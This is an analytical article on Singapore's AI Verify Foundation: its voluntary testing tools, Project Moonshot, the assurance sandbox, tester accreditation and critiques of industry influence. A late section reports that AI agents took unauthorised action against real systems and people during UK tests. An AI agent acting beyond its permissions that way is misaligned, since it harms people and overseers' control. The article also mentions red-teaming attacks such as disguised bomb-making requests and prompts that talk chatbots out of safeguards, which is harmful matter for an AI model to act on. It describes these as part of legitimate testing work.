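# Criticism and assessment of the AI Verify Foundation's voluntary, industry-partnered approach

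## What is the AI Verify Foundation, and what does it ask of companies?

The AI Verify Foundation is a not-for-profit organisation in Singapore that publishes free, open-source software and guidance for testing artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Using these tools is voluntary, and companies can run them on their own systems without an outsider present. According to its *About the Foundation* page, the foundation is a wholly owned subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that both regulates and promotes Singapore's digital economy. The foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* page lists IMDA, Google, Microsoft and other large technology firms as premier members.

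Critics dispute how much this kind of testing proves and how much the member firms influence it. They also ask whether it can replace binding law like Europe's. Most of them address Singapore's voluntary approach to AI as a whole rather than the foundation alone. The distinction matters because the foundation supplies tools and does not make law.

AI Verify is older than the foundation. Josephine Teo, then Singapore's Minister for Communications and Information, announced it at Davos in May 2022 as a pilot with a testing framework and a software toolkit. IMDA had developed both with the Personal Data Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator. The government's launch release, *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), described a "Minimum Viable Product", a version with just enough features for early users to try and comment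 on. Ten companies had already tried it and given feedback. According to IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)*, more than 50 companies, including Dell, Hitachi and IBM, then took an interest in the pilot. IMDA says it set up the foundation because AI testing was immature and it wanted outside expertise to help develop the tools. It unveiled the foundation in June 2023, as it recounts in *Responsible AI boosts consumer trust and business growth in Singapore* (2024), and published the AI Verify code on GitHub the same month.

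### From principle to evidence

The framework starts from 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and one that combines inclusive growth with social and environmental well-being. Each principle has desired outcomes. Each outcome has one or more processes the company should follow, and each process has a kind of evidence that would show the company followed it.

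The *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists outcomes throughout, with processes for achieving them and the evidence for each process. Under transparency, for example, one outcome is that people who deal with an AI system know its purpose, limits and risks. If a bank offers its customers a chatbot, one process is to add labels or disclaimers so that users know they are dealing with a machine, and the evidence is documentation of those labels. Someone at the bank then marks the check Yes, No or Not Applicable, with room for an explanation.

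The foundation's user guide, *Complete Process Checklist*, defines a Yes as meaning that the company has implemented the criterion "with documentary evidence". The answer therefore describes the bank's procedures and paperwork, and reflects the chatbot's behaviour only indirectly. The evidence the framework calls for is of the label, although it also suggests interviews or observation to find out whether users misunderstand what they are talking to.

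The 2023 checklist had 85 of these process checks. The foundation extended the framework to generative AI in May 2025, and the generative version now on its website has 106. Safety checks rose from 9 to 17, fairness checks fell from 10 to 6, and explainability has one check in both versions.

### What the software measures

Process checks cover all 11 principles. Technical tests, which run the company's model on data, cover three: explainability, robustness and fairness. The original toolkit uses black-box testing, as the foundation's technical guide *How it works* explains. The company loads a model file and a test dataset, and the software examines the model's inputs and outputs. The toolkit packages existing open-source testing libraries, according to *AI Verify*, a 2023 explainer by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank.

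For explainability, the software estimates how much each input, such as income or loan size, contributed to the model's predictions. For robustness, it alters the test data to try to cause errors and measures how far accuracy falls. The fairness test uses known correct answers to compare the model's errors across groups of people. The company chooses which groups to compare and, with the help of a decision tree in the software, which measure of error to use.

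At the end, the company has a summary report. The foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) illustrates what a reader would get, using invented data for a model that predicts whether loan applicants will default. The summary page shows that all three technical tests ran. Of the 85 process checks, 32 are marked Yes, 29 No and 24 Not Applicable. The page also counts tests that "failed to complete", which means that the software did not finish running, regardless of how the model performed.

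The model's accuracy drops from 50% to 26% when the software disturbs the data. The commentary calls the drop large and suggests remedies, such as adding noise to the training data. It does not discuss the starting accuracy of 50%, which is no better than chance on a yes-or-no question.

The imaginary model uses both race and gender as inputs, but the fairness test covers only gender, because that is the attribute the imaginary company selected. The gaps in error between the two gender groups are 0.04 or less, and the report makes no further recommendation if the company considers gaps of that size acceptable. The data are dummies, so the results don't reflect on any real lender, but the example shows that a reader gets measurements, the company's own answers and some advice, with no overall verdict. A company doesn't have to show the report to any outside reader, since public reporting is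 one of the process checks and the company can answer No to it.

### Project Moonshot

In 2023 this software could not have tested the bank's chatbot. The foundation's leaflet from that June, *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit*, stated that the toolkit "Cannot test generative AI/LLMs". (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.) The toolkit handled models that sort cases into categories or predict a number, whose outputs a tester can compare with correct answers. A chatbot writes free text, and for most of what it might write, a tester has no correct answer to use for comparison.

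Project Moonshot, which the foundation launched in May 2024, is a separate open-source toolkit for testing applications that run on language models. It combines benchmarking and red teaming. Benchmarking means asking the system a fixed set of questions and scoring the replies. The AI Verify Foundation's 2024 primer on Moonshot calls these "exam questions". One example is the true-or-false statement that nasi lemak is an Indian rice dish with braised chicken, which a chatbot serving Singaporeans should recognise as false because the dish is Malay. In red teaming, people or programs try to provoke misbehaviour with hostile prompts, such as the primer's example of a request for bomb-making instructions disguised as a question about a book.

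Users can connect Moonshot to a commercial model with an access key, or to their own application by writing a short piece of code, according to the AI Verify Foundation's online guide to Moonshot. The bank would want to write the code, because its customers use the model only through a product that adds the bank's instructions, documents and filters, and that product needs testing. The bank can also add its own questions and keep the results in-house.

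Moonshot's core benchmarks follow a Starter Kit of voluntary guidelines from IMDA, and they cover five risks. In the bank's case these might look as follows:

| Risk | What it could mean for the bank's chatbot |
|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | It quotes an interest rate that does not exist |
| Bias in decision making | It steers some groups of customers away from loans |
| Undesirable content | It insults a customer |
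| Data leakage | It reveals another customer's details |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | A user talks it out of its safeguards |

The method also includes confidence intervals, which show how much of a score might be due to chance, and a closer reading of the cases where the system failed. Both are sensible, but neither sets how good a score has to be. Under the 2025 framework, the company should run benchmarks and red teaming before deployment, then find the relevant people to decide whether the scores are acceptable for the intended use. Its examples are the system's owner, the product manager and the risk team, all of whom would normally work for the bank.

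In October 2026, IMDA announced a further starter kit for testing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The bank would need this kit if it let the chatbot move money. Chee (2026) reported in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* that testers check whether an agent reached the right result, which tools it used, what information it accessed and whether it kept to its permissions.

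### Who vouches for the result

Much of the argument over AI Verify depends on four terms that are easy to confuse. One is self-assessment, in which the bank's own staff test the chatbot and fill in the checklist. IMDA designed the 2022 pilot for self-assessment so that models and data would stay inside the company.

In third-party testing, the bank pays a separate firm to run the tests. The foundation says its original toolkit supports both this and self-assessment. In 2025 it ran a trial that paired companies with specialist testers, which it wrote up in *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. An outside firm has less reason than the bank's product team to want a good score, though it still has some because the bank is its customer.

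Accreditation is a judgement about the testing firm. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that the foundation named its first five accredited firms in October 2026, and that recognition lasts a year and covers specific kinds of testing. If the bank hires one of the five, it knows that the foundation has examined the firm's competence, but hiring the firm does not accredit the chatbot. The foundation's page on the *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* says accreditation is "not a guarantee or certification" that AI systems are completely safe.

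Certifying the chatbot would mean that an independent body declares it meets set criteria. Someone would have to set those criteria first, and the makers of AI Verify chose not to.

### The limits its makers stated

In its 2022 launch release, the government said that AI Verify "does not define ethical standards" and that it checks what developers claim about their own systems. It also warned that it could not guarantee that a tested system would be completely safe or free from risks or biases. The 2023 leaflet put the first point more bluntly, as "no pass or fail". A company can therefore truthfully say that it ran the tests and report the results, but not that its system passed.

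The framework lacked a pass mark partly because of timing. Its design allowed for thresholds, meaning recognised values that a result should reach, which regulators or standards bodies might supply. The Future of Privacy Forum reported that the pilot version contained none because AI, its uses and the methods for testing it were all changing too fast. It also reported that IMDA meant to collect metrics and thresholds for particular contexts as more companies used the tool. Under the 2025 text, people picked by the company still decide whether a chatbot's safety scores are acceptable.

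AI Verify's makers said in 2022 that it does not certify systems as safe, so critics who raise this point are repeating the makers' own disclaimer. Critics would have a more serious objection if they could show that customers or business partners read more into a report than it contains, or that Singapore relies on such reports where it should require something stronger.

### The official case for starting this way

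*Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, is the fullest early defence of AI Verify and sets out IMDA's reasoning at the time of the pilot. Singapore had already published guidelines and a self-assessment guide, and the article says of these that "Voluntary self-assessment is a start." The next step was to make companies' claims verifiable, which required standard tests.

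There was no agreed standard for a good result, so companies would start by testing themselves against their own benchmarks. As more of them ran the same tests, IMDA and industry could agree on what counted as acceptable for each principle in each industry, and take the results to international standards bodies. The article also describes a later stage with independent testing firms, and certification bodies that would approve the testers' reports and certify claims about a model's performance.

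The argument is reasonable but incomplete. A pass mark set by officials before anyone knows how to measure what is being tested would give false comfort, and companies might work toward the wrong number. The word "verifiable" is the weak point, because when a company tests its own model on its own data and keeps both in-house, an outsider can read the report but cannot rerun the test. The plan needs its later stages to make outside verification possible, and the first accredited testers arrived more than four years after the pilot.

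Teo made the political case for AI Verify in *Shaping robust governance of AI* (The Business Times, 2024), an opinion article adapted from a conference speech. She wrote that AI Verify is "by no means a perfect tool" but "fills a gap between being worried and actually doing something about it". Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, had called the regulation of AI "the art of the possible, the attainable, and the next best", and Teo presented Project Moonshot as another such "next best". She argued that regulation is necessary but insufficient, because AI has so many uses that the organisations deploying it must understand its limits themselves, and they need tools to do so.

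Teo compared the free test kit with inaction, and it is plainly an improvement on that. She did not directly address the harder comparison, with compulsory testing. She argued instead that existing laws, updated where necessary, already cover many of the harms AI can do, and said that Singapore had no immediate plans for a general AI law.

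## What does a voluntary test prove without certification?

A company that tests its own chatbot learns something about it, but critics of voluntary testing doubt that outsiders learn much, because the company makes every choice that leads to a published result. The bank from the earlier examples decides whether to test, which risks to examine, how good a score has to be, and what, if anything, to publish.

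Suppose two banks each have a chatbot that answers 94% of a set of test questions correctly (the figures are invented). One bank set a minimum of 95% before the test, so it holds the product back and repairs it. The other sees its score first, then sets a minimum of 90% and announces that its chatbot met the bank's own safety threshold. The first bank makes the same announcement after finishing its repairs, and a customer who reads both cannot tell the two banks apart. A customer learns no more from a missing report, because the bank may have skipped the test, done badly on it, or done well and seen no reason to publish.

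Customers can't check and compare test results if each bank uses its own questions and its own threshold. If they could, market pressure might in theory make up for the lack of certification, because firms with good results have a reason to publish them and customers could learn to distrust firms that publish nothing. Still, in 2022 the Ministry of Communications and Information invited companies in the pilot to use AI Verify reports to "demonstrate transparency and build trust".

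### The objection in print

The published versions of this objection concern Singapore's voluntary approach as a whole, which includes the foundation's tools. Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025), in *Governing intelligence*, wrote that the absence of strict regulatory mechanisms "raises questions about long-term accountability", particularly as generative AI adds risks such as misinformation. But they doubt that every country must eventually adopt a general AI law, and they note that people harmed by AI in Singapore can already sue under contract or tort law, or rely on the data protection statute. They suggest adding stronger accountability measures to the collaborative model.

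*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, Adarsh R S and colleagues, 2026) compares official AI policies in seven countries and the European Union. It finds that Singapore's approach depends heavily on voluntary adoption and creates neither penalties nor a general right to a remedy for people harmed by AI. The paper also credits Singapore with guidance that officials can update faster than legislation. The comparison covers only written policies, so it cannot show whether companies in Singapore behave worse than companies under stricter law.

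*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) contains a similar finding about IMDA and the foundation's 2024 governance framework for generative AI. The framework proposed a baseline set of safety tests and, eventually, accreditation, but put no duty on the companies that provide AI.

Jasmin Lau, a minister of state in Singapore's government, said in *MOS Jasmin Lau’s Speech at KPMG Singapore’s Launch of Trusted AI Centre* (2026) that someone whose loan, job application or medical referral depends on an AI system has a right to understand the decision and to challenge it. But neither AI Verify nor the wider set of voluntary frameworks gives that person such a right. A rejected borrower would have to find a claim in some other law, and the bank would hold the test results.

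### When outsiders run the tests

An obvious remedy is to have someone other than the company do the testing. The foundation and IMDA tried this in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, launched in February 2025. By May they had paired 17 deployers (organisations that use an AI application) with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. The foundation's ground rules required each application to be in use or intended for use, and to be tested by an organisation other than its builder or deployer. The pilot covered the applications' technical performance and excluded paperwork.

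The applications included an airport's virtual assistant, a tool for money-laundering investigators and a summariser of medical reports. Twelve of the 17 served a company's own staff and five outside users. Most also kept a person in the loop, so the pilot provides more evidence about AI that assists employees than about AI that deals with the public unsupervised.

The AI Verify Foundation reported that deciding what to test was hard. Deployers cared most about accuracy and robustness, the rules of their own industry, and harmful content. Testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in applications open to outsiders. They mostly used question sets made for each application, and many added red teaming or simulations of unusual situations. Nobody already had the right test data, so people and AI tools had to produce it.

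Grading the answers was also a problem. The two most popular methods were human review and "LLMs-as-judges", in which a language model marks the application's answers. Human review is too slow for large tests. A model can mark thousands of answers cheaply but can make mistakes, so the foundation advises checking its marks against human graders' marks. It also recommends inspecting the intermediate steps inside an application, because the final answer alone may not show where an error arose. In a joint statement reported by The Straits Times, IMDA and the foundation said human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results.

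These findings are candid and useful to anyone testing a chatbot, but they also show why hiring an outside tester does not settle the objection. If experts must use their judgement to choose the risks, write the questions and grade the answers, two competent firms can test the same chatbot and disagree. The pilot's participants knew this, and in AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, which collects their views, they ask for standards that would give consistent results: "same system, two testers = same outcome". Yifan Jia of the testing firm AIDX wanted results from different tools and vendors to be comparable. Until they are, a bank that can choose its tester can end up, deliberately or by chance, with one whose methods favour its product.

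### What the sandbox keeps private

In July 2025 the pilot became a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Like the pilot, it matches deployers with testers and covers applications but not the foundation models beneath them. Under the terms in IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the results stay confidential to the deployer and the tester. IMDA, the foundation or another regulator receives them only if the deployer or tester asks to share them and the recipient agrees. Sector regulators may take part, at least as observers, but a participant can keep them out. On whether any regulator would certify the applications, the document says that regulators are "not expected to provide regulatory certainty", even if they take part.

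Participants do have to publish something, in a set format that covers "limited details (not actual test results)". One of the sandbox's published cases shows what that means for a reader. Changi General Hospital and the testing firm Guardrails AI tested a chatbot that lets junior doctors look up guidelines on diagnosis, treatment and medication doses, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). Applied to that chatbot, the format works out as follows:

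| What the format calls for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| How the chatbot is built and which foundation model it uses | Whether a later version behaves the same way |
| Which risks the hospital and the tester considered | How it would have done on risks they set aside |
| The tests, tools and metrics they chose | How often the chatbot gave a wrong dose |
| The threshold that separated good results from bad | Whether the chatbot met it |
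| The difficulties of testing, and the effort it took | Whether the hospital changed the chatbot afterwards |

A hospital that follows the format exactly publishes the pass mark but not the chatbot's score, though participants may choose to disclose more. Another hospital planning a similar test could use the account to copy the method and avoid the mistakes. The account would be much less useful to a patient, or to a doctor deciding whether to trust the chatbot on a dose.

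The sandbox also has a selection problem. Firms volunteer, and an application qualifies only if it adds something new to what IMDA and the foundation already know, such as an unfamiliar type of AI or an industry that the pilot did not cover. This is a sensible way to learn about testing, but it makes the sandbox's cases a poor guide to how well AI applications in Singapore work in general.

### The case for waiting

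Officials still defend the lack of certification as a matter of timing, as IMDA did during the 2022 pilot. Siew (2025), in *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections*, reported a speech by Josephine Teo, by then Minister for Digital Development and Information, on the day the sandbox opened. Teo called the everyday use of AI without proper testing "a serious gap that needs to be filled". She hoped companies would help create "soft" standards first, as the basis for formal ones later.

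The Global AI Assurance Pilot supports her point about timing. Its testers mostly used custom-made questions and grading methods that they only partly trusted, so there was still a real risk in 2025 of setting the wrong pass mark.

Confidentiality can also be defended on practical grounds. A hospital that had to publish its chatbot's error rate, or hand it to a regulator, might decide not to invite a tester in. That would deprive the hospital of information about its chatbot and IMDA of experience with testing.

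Both arguments have merit, but they don't justify the whole arrangement. The immaturity of the tests is a good reason not to set a pass mark but a weak reason to withhold scores, since a company can publish a score along with the method and its uncertainties and let readers judge it. The concern about scaring firms away applies only while testing is voluntary, because IMDA would not have to coax the hospital to test if the law required it.

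Some officials sound less patient than others. Choy Sauw Kook, a director-general at the government agency Enterprise Singapore, said, "Standards can no longer follow mature markets", according to the regulatory news service MLex. She argued that standards must develop alongside new technologies, and that adoption depends on certification and accreditation.

Singapore has begun to act on this view by proposing an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI. According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, the standard should make results easier to reproduce and compare. That would address the cause of the two-banks problem, because customers could compare the banks even without an official pass mark if both had to use the same method and report the score.

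Singapore already has a form of AI certification, but it covers how an organisation manages its AI rather than individual AI systems. Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025) announced the scheme, which is built on an international standard. A company can meet that standard by having sound procedures for running AI projects, but this doesn't establish that a given chatbot quotes the right interest rate.

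In a report, the testing firm Resaro and the non-profit Partnership on AI propose grading applications on a five-level scale, with separate indicators for each use, rather than giving them a single pass mark, according to Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance*. They favour continuing assessment over one-time certification. Resaro sells testing, so it would gain from repeat business, but a grade carries more information than a pass. The grade would help outsiders only if companies published it.

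### Accrediting the testers

The foundation has so far responded mainly by accrediting testing firms. Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026. On 14 October, as Chee reported, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, named the first five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The programme addresses a problem for buyers. Companies struggled to find a capable AI testing firm because there was no clear definition of a qualified one, as Singapore's Economic Development Board said when it publicised the plan (EDB, 2026).

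The AI Verify Foundation published its accreditation criteria before the launch. The technical assessment checks the testing services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit. The other criteria cover the firm's track record, finances, capacity to do the work, and ability to deliver what it advertises. A firm must also commit to business activity in Singapore, which has more to do with economic promotion than with skill at testing. The foundation charges nothing for application or accreditation, so it loses no fee income by turning a firm away.

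The foundation accredits firms that test AI, but Singapore does not certify the AI systems themselves. Some coverage could give a hurried reader the wrong impression. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) used "certify" for the accreditation of testers and opened by saying that accredited firms would "verify the integrity" of an organisation's AI. The foundation warns buyers that an assessment covers an agreed set of risks at one moment. It does not cover later updates, newly emerging risks or problems that arise when a system connects to someone else's software. The organisation that hires the tester remains responsible for deciding which risks to accept.

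Even if the tester is accredited, the bank still picks it, pays it, agrees with it on what to test, and can keep the report private. A tester that finds too many problems may not get the next contract. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities paid for the ratings on them, and many of those ratings turned out to be far too generous.

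Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion, a testing firm that had shown interest in the programme, told a foundation event that accreditation lets a firm prove "we are competent, there is independence". The published criteria support the claim of competence. They cover skill, standing, finances, operations and business scope, but not how a firm will stay independent of a client who pays it. Annual renewal gives the foundation some leverage over a firm that does shoddy work, but only if the foundation learns of the work, which clients need not publish.

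The foundation also knows most of these firms well. AIDX, Knovel, Resaro and Vulcan carried out nine of the 13 tests in the sandbox's latest group of cases, and staff from AIDX and Resaro had asked for common standards or accreditation during the pilot. Watching the firms work probably helped the foundation judge their competence. But it also means the foundation recruits testers, introduces them to customers and then decides which deserve its approval. A separate accreditor would have less at stake in the scheme's success.

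Test results can also go out of date, a problem Lau raised in her speech. AI systems change when their makers retrain them or when their input data shifts, and a company that rents its model from a supplier may not know that the model has changed. If audits take months and updates take days, she said, "your assurance is always behind". She proposed continuous monitoring with the help of AI. She was speaking at the opening of a KPMG centre that intends to provide this sort of service, but the problem applies to any test done at a single point in time, whoever carries it out.

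### Uptake and effect

The AI Verify Foundation says that by May 2026 its sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors. GovInsider dates that count from February 2025, so the total includes the pilot's 17. The foundation also reported about 200 member organisations in 2025. These figures measure interest in the foundation and participation in its programmes, but not how many companies run AI Verify or Moonshot on their own systems. That number would be hard to count because anyone can download the software and use it without telling the foundation.

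They also don't show whether testing makes products better. It may well, since a deployer that pays an outside firm to find faults has good reason to fix them. Showing this would take before-and-after results, such as the Changi chatbot's rate of wrong doses when testing began and after repairs, or cases in which a deployer delayed or dropped a product because of a test. The sandbox's reporting format calls for neither, although IMDA and the foundation could add both without setting a pass mark.

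## Do its industry partners shape what the foundation tests, and what is left out?

Companies hold eight of the nine votes on the committee that steers the AI Verify Foundation, and IMDA, which owns the foundation, holds the ninth. At its launch in June 2023, the foundation had seven premier members, its top tier: IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company owned by Singapore's state investor, Temasek. According to Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023), a copy of the official launch release, the seven would "set strategic directions and development roadmap of AI Verify".

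The AI Verify Foundation now lists nine premier members. Amazon's cloud business AWS, Dell and the testing firm Resaro have joined, while Aicadium is now listed as a general member, which carries no vote. Bodies linked to the Singaporean state have therefore gone from two votes in seven to one in nine. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have two votes between them.

Under the AI Verify Foundation's membership charter, each premier member appoints one voting representative to a Governing Committee. The committee offers "guidance" on strategy, but its duties also include "setting the direction" of the product roadmap, the plan for which tools the foundation builds or improves next. Members aim for consensus and vote if they can't reach it. With nine members, six make a quorum and four of those six can carry a decision, so the companies could settle the roadmap even if IMDA voted against them or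 was absent.

IMDA can probably still make the final decision. The companies are members by contract but "not constitutional members" of the foundation, so they lack the rights company law gives to members of such a body. As owner, IMDA could presumably overrule the committee, though doing so would risk losing the partners it set up the foundation to attract.

Outsiders can't see how this works in practice, because the committee's proceedings are confidential unless it decides otherwise. The AI Verify Foundation's *About the Foundation* page names the owner but doesn't list the directors or membership fees.

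### The capture argument

Regulatory capture happens when an industry comes to steer the public bodies that are supposed to oversee it. The foundation doesn't regulate anyone, so the worry here is the milder one that firms selling AI help decide how their customers and the public will judge it.

IMDA consulted AWS, Google, Meta and Microsoft, among others, when it first developed AI Verify. Google is also working with IMDA and the benchmarking group MLCommons on new safety benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore and Google expand partnership on frontier AI deployment*. In AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say*, BGA, a member and government-relations consultancy, describes the foundation as "an opportunity for companies to shape" the joint development of AI testing and regulation. IBM said in IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say* that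 it supports the framework in its own AI governance platform, so that product benefits if more companies adopt AI Verify.

A member could protect its products by influencing which tests the foundation builds first, without weakening any of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that the foundation's staff proposed publicly ranking the leading models by how often they give bank customers wrong answers. Firms near the bottom would not have to oppose the ranking. They could say that a tool for testing agents was more urgent, which might be true, and the ranking would be postponed. Outsiders would still see the foundation release useful tools, and would not learn that the ranking had been put off.

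IMDA has mixed motives too. In the launch release, it described its job as fostering growth in the technology and media sectors "in concert with progressive regulations". IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation list reducing "testing-related barriers to GenAI adoption" first among the purposes of IMDA's testing sandbox. That goal gives IMDA some reason to prefer tests that reassure buyers.

The capture argument can hold even if the state chose to accommodate companies. *A Difficult Act to Maintain* (2025), published in Issues in Science and Technology, is a reply by the director of Singapore Management University's Centre for Digital Law to an essay by Manoj Harjani. It covers Singapore's light regulation of AI in general and doesn't mention the foundation. The director calls this approach "a political and economic settlement" that strengthens Singapore's place in the digital economy by easing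 flows of capital and technology instead of governing them more directly. The director also disputes the idea that innovation needs protection from government, arguing that decades of public investment helped create the AI industry. The reply suggests that Singapore may need to reconsider how much latitude it gives technology firms, and perhaps harden its rules sector by sector.

If this is right, state ownership is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the state protects the public from the firms on the committee only when its goals differ from the firms' goals.

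Araz Taeihagh, a public policy scholar at the National University of Singapore (NUS), has a similar concern about large technology firms worldwide. NUS's *Big Tech Doesn't Just Build the Tools. It Shapes the Rules* (2026) reports that he and his co-authors call these firms "super policy entrepreneurs" because they influence which problems governments notice and which solutions look practical, and also own the technology that governments use. The researchers expected more clashes between governments and these firms but found what Taeihagh calls "symbiosis". He argues that discussion of technology has become technocratic, leaving decisions to a few experts with little public participation. A committee of company representatives that meets in private fits that description. But he also says that states are far from passive and that public backlash can still stop the firms from getting their way.

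### What the evidence shows

No documented decision shows the premier members weakening, delaying or blocking a test. The capture argument against the foundation therefore rests on incentives and voting rules. The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring, because the meetings are confidential and a test that never reached the roadmap would leave no public record.

The visible changes to the tools don't settle the question either. Google and Microsoft were already selling generative AI when the foundation built Project Moonshot to test it, and a committee determined to protect its members' products would be unlikely to build such a tool. The generative version of the framework has fewer fairness checks than the 2023 version, but the count alone doesn't show who wanted the change or whether the remaining checks are weaker.

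Defenders of the arrangement can also point out that the code is open source, under a permissive licence that lets anyone read, copy and alter it. If a new version of Moonshot marked insulting replies more leniently, a programmer could find the change and publish a stricter version. Open code is therefore a good safeguard against weakened tests, but it doesn't address tests that the foundation leaves out.

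The best argument for involving industry partners is that many of the people who know how AI systems fail work in industry, and the foundation would probably write worse tests without them. Its executive director, Shameek Kundu, helped build an AI testing business at the start-up TruEra and was earlier chief data officer at Standard Chartered, according to his profile on the OECD's AI policy site.

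That is a reason to consult companies, but it doesn't justify giving them eight of the nine votes. The foundation already gets help from firms without giving them a vote. Moonshot's design partners and contributors included the hospital group Thomson Medical, the telecoms company Singtel and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, none of them a premier member. The software company H2O.ai, also not a premier member, contributed to the project in 2024, according to Business Wire. FAR.AI and Concordia AI, two AI safety organisations, are listed as general members in the foundation's collection of statements. The foundation could address much of the worry about industry capture by giving a vote to an organisation like these and publishing the committee's minutes.

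The companies' interests also differ. Google, Microsoft and AWS compete with one another, while Resaro earns more if the foundation encourages more testing. Resaro is in an awkward position because it has a vote on the committee and is also one of the foundation's accredited testers. The charter does not give the committee a role in individual accreditations, but a rival that the foundation turned down might reasonably ask how the foundation keeps Resaro's two roles separate.

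### Applications but not models

The sandbox covers only applications, so it leaves out tests of the models they are built on. These are the tests AI suppliers would exclude if they wanted to exclude any, and AWS, Google, IBM and Microsoft all offer such models to other businesses. If a bank builds a chatbot on one of them and the chatbot invents an interest rate, the error counts in the sandbox as a problem with the bank's product.

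This exclusion suits the suppliers, but a practical reason for it is at least as plausible as their influence. The bank can fix the chatbot's instructions, documents and filters after a test because it controls them, but it can't retrain a model it rents. The exclusion also applies only to the sandbox. Elsewhere in the foundation's work, Moonshot can test a commercial model directly, including a premier member's.

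The sandbox covers the risks it does because it tests applications. It takes its main risks, such as hallucination and adversarial prompts, from IMDA's Starter Kit, though its 2025 terms did not yet include bias in decision making. Participants should also consider product-specific matters, such as harm to health, financial loss and whether a human can step in. They may leave out parts of the kit, but IMDA and the foundation want to hear why.

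These risks are sensible ones for a bank or a hospital to test, and are mostly ways a product can fail its users or the company that runs it. Frontier risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable models, is different because the victims may have no connection with the product. For example, the model inside a bank's chatbot might also be able to help a criminal break into a power company. Testing the chatbot would be unlikely to reveal this, because the bank's instructions and filters keep conversations on banking, and the criminal would use the model outside the chatbot.

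*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* points out that a model acquires dangerous capabilities in training and passes them to every system built on it, but that these capabilities are "not visible from any single application". Such dangers have already appeared in practice. The paper notes that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers described agents that had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten evaluation runs.

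Lim How Khang, who teaches law and computer science at Singapore Management University, is broadly sympathetic to Singapore's approach but sees the same gap. In *Assurance as Infrastructure* (2026), Lim writes that most AI harms occur where a sector regulator can see them, such as in a bank or a clinic. But a failure in a foundation model, or an AI-assisted cyberattack launched from abroad, may involve no company in Singapore that could have run a test. Lim calls these risks "the hardest for a deployer-centred assurance model to reach" and expects security agencies or future laws to deal with them.

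Harjani's essay *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), which also deals with Singapore's approach as a whole, argues that the debate concentrates on accidental harm, such as bias, and pays too little attention to deliberate misuse or manipulation of AI. His main examples are attacks that fool a self-driving car or a face-recognition lock. The foundation's tools partly address this with red teaming, but that protects the chatbot from attackers and does not show what attackers could do with the model itself.

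Harjani also observes that Singapore has "assiduously avoided" the debate over superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and has preferred to work on problems it can address now. He doubts this will be enough, since some forecasts put superintelligence only a few years away.

### How rarely anyone requires the missing tests

Two kinds of test are directly relevant to frontier risk. Uplift testing measures how much a model helps someone do harm beyond what they could already do, for instance by comparing people who have the model with people who have only a search engine. Controllability testing checks whether people can stop or override a system, and whether it resists.

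The mapping paper found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI across the twenty jurisdictions it studied, none of which hosts a frontier developer. Two of the provisions, one from the EU and one from the UK, mention uplift testing. Four mention controllability testing, three from the Australian state of New South Wales and one from India. Singapore has neither, like most of the jurisdictions studied. The paper covers only official documents and excludes defence and national security, so governments may be doing more than it records.

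The foundation does better on weapons. Six provisions in the sample call for assessing, before a model is released, whether it could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Five come from the EU and the sixth is in the 2025 AI Verify framework, so the foundation has not ignored frontier risk altogether. But the framework is voluntary, and a bank that used it would have little means of assessing whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent.

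### Singapore's other AI safety work

The natural reply is that a gap in the foundation's tests matters only if nobody else fills it. Testing a bank's chatbot and testing a model for weapons knowledge take different skills and access, and Singapore has other bodies and projects for the second kind of work.

| Body or project | What it covers | Can it examine a frontier model before release? |
|---|---|---|
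| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Research and testing on AI safety | Only if the developer agrees |
| Singapore Consensus (2025) | Priorities for AI safety research | No, it is a research agenda |
| IMDA's agreement with Microsoft (June 2026) | Joint research, shared information and a framework for access to frontier models | Not in itself, though it may lead to access |
| Guide to testing agents (October 2026) | Agents that a company is about to deploy | No, it covers the finished agent |
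| Government's agreement with Anthropic (October 2026) | Model evaluation, responsible adoption and incident response | Possibly, if Anthropic offers access |

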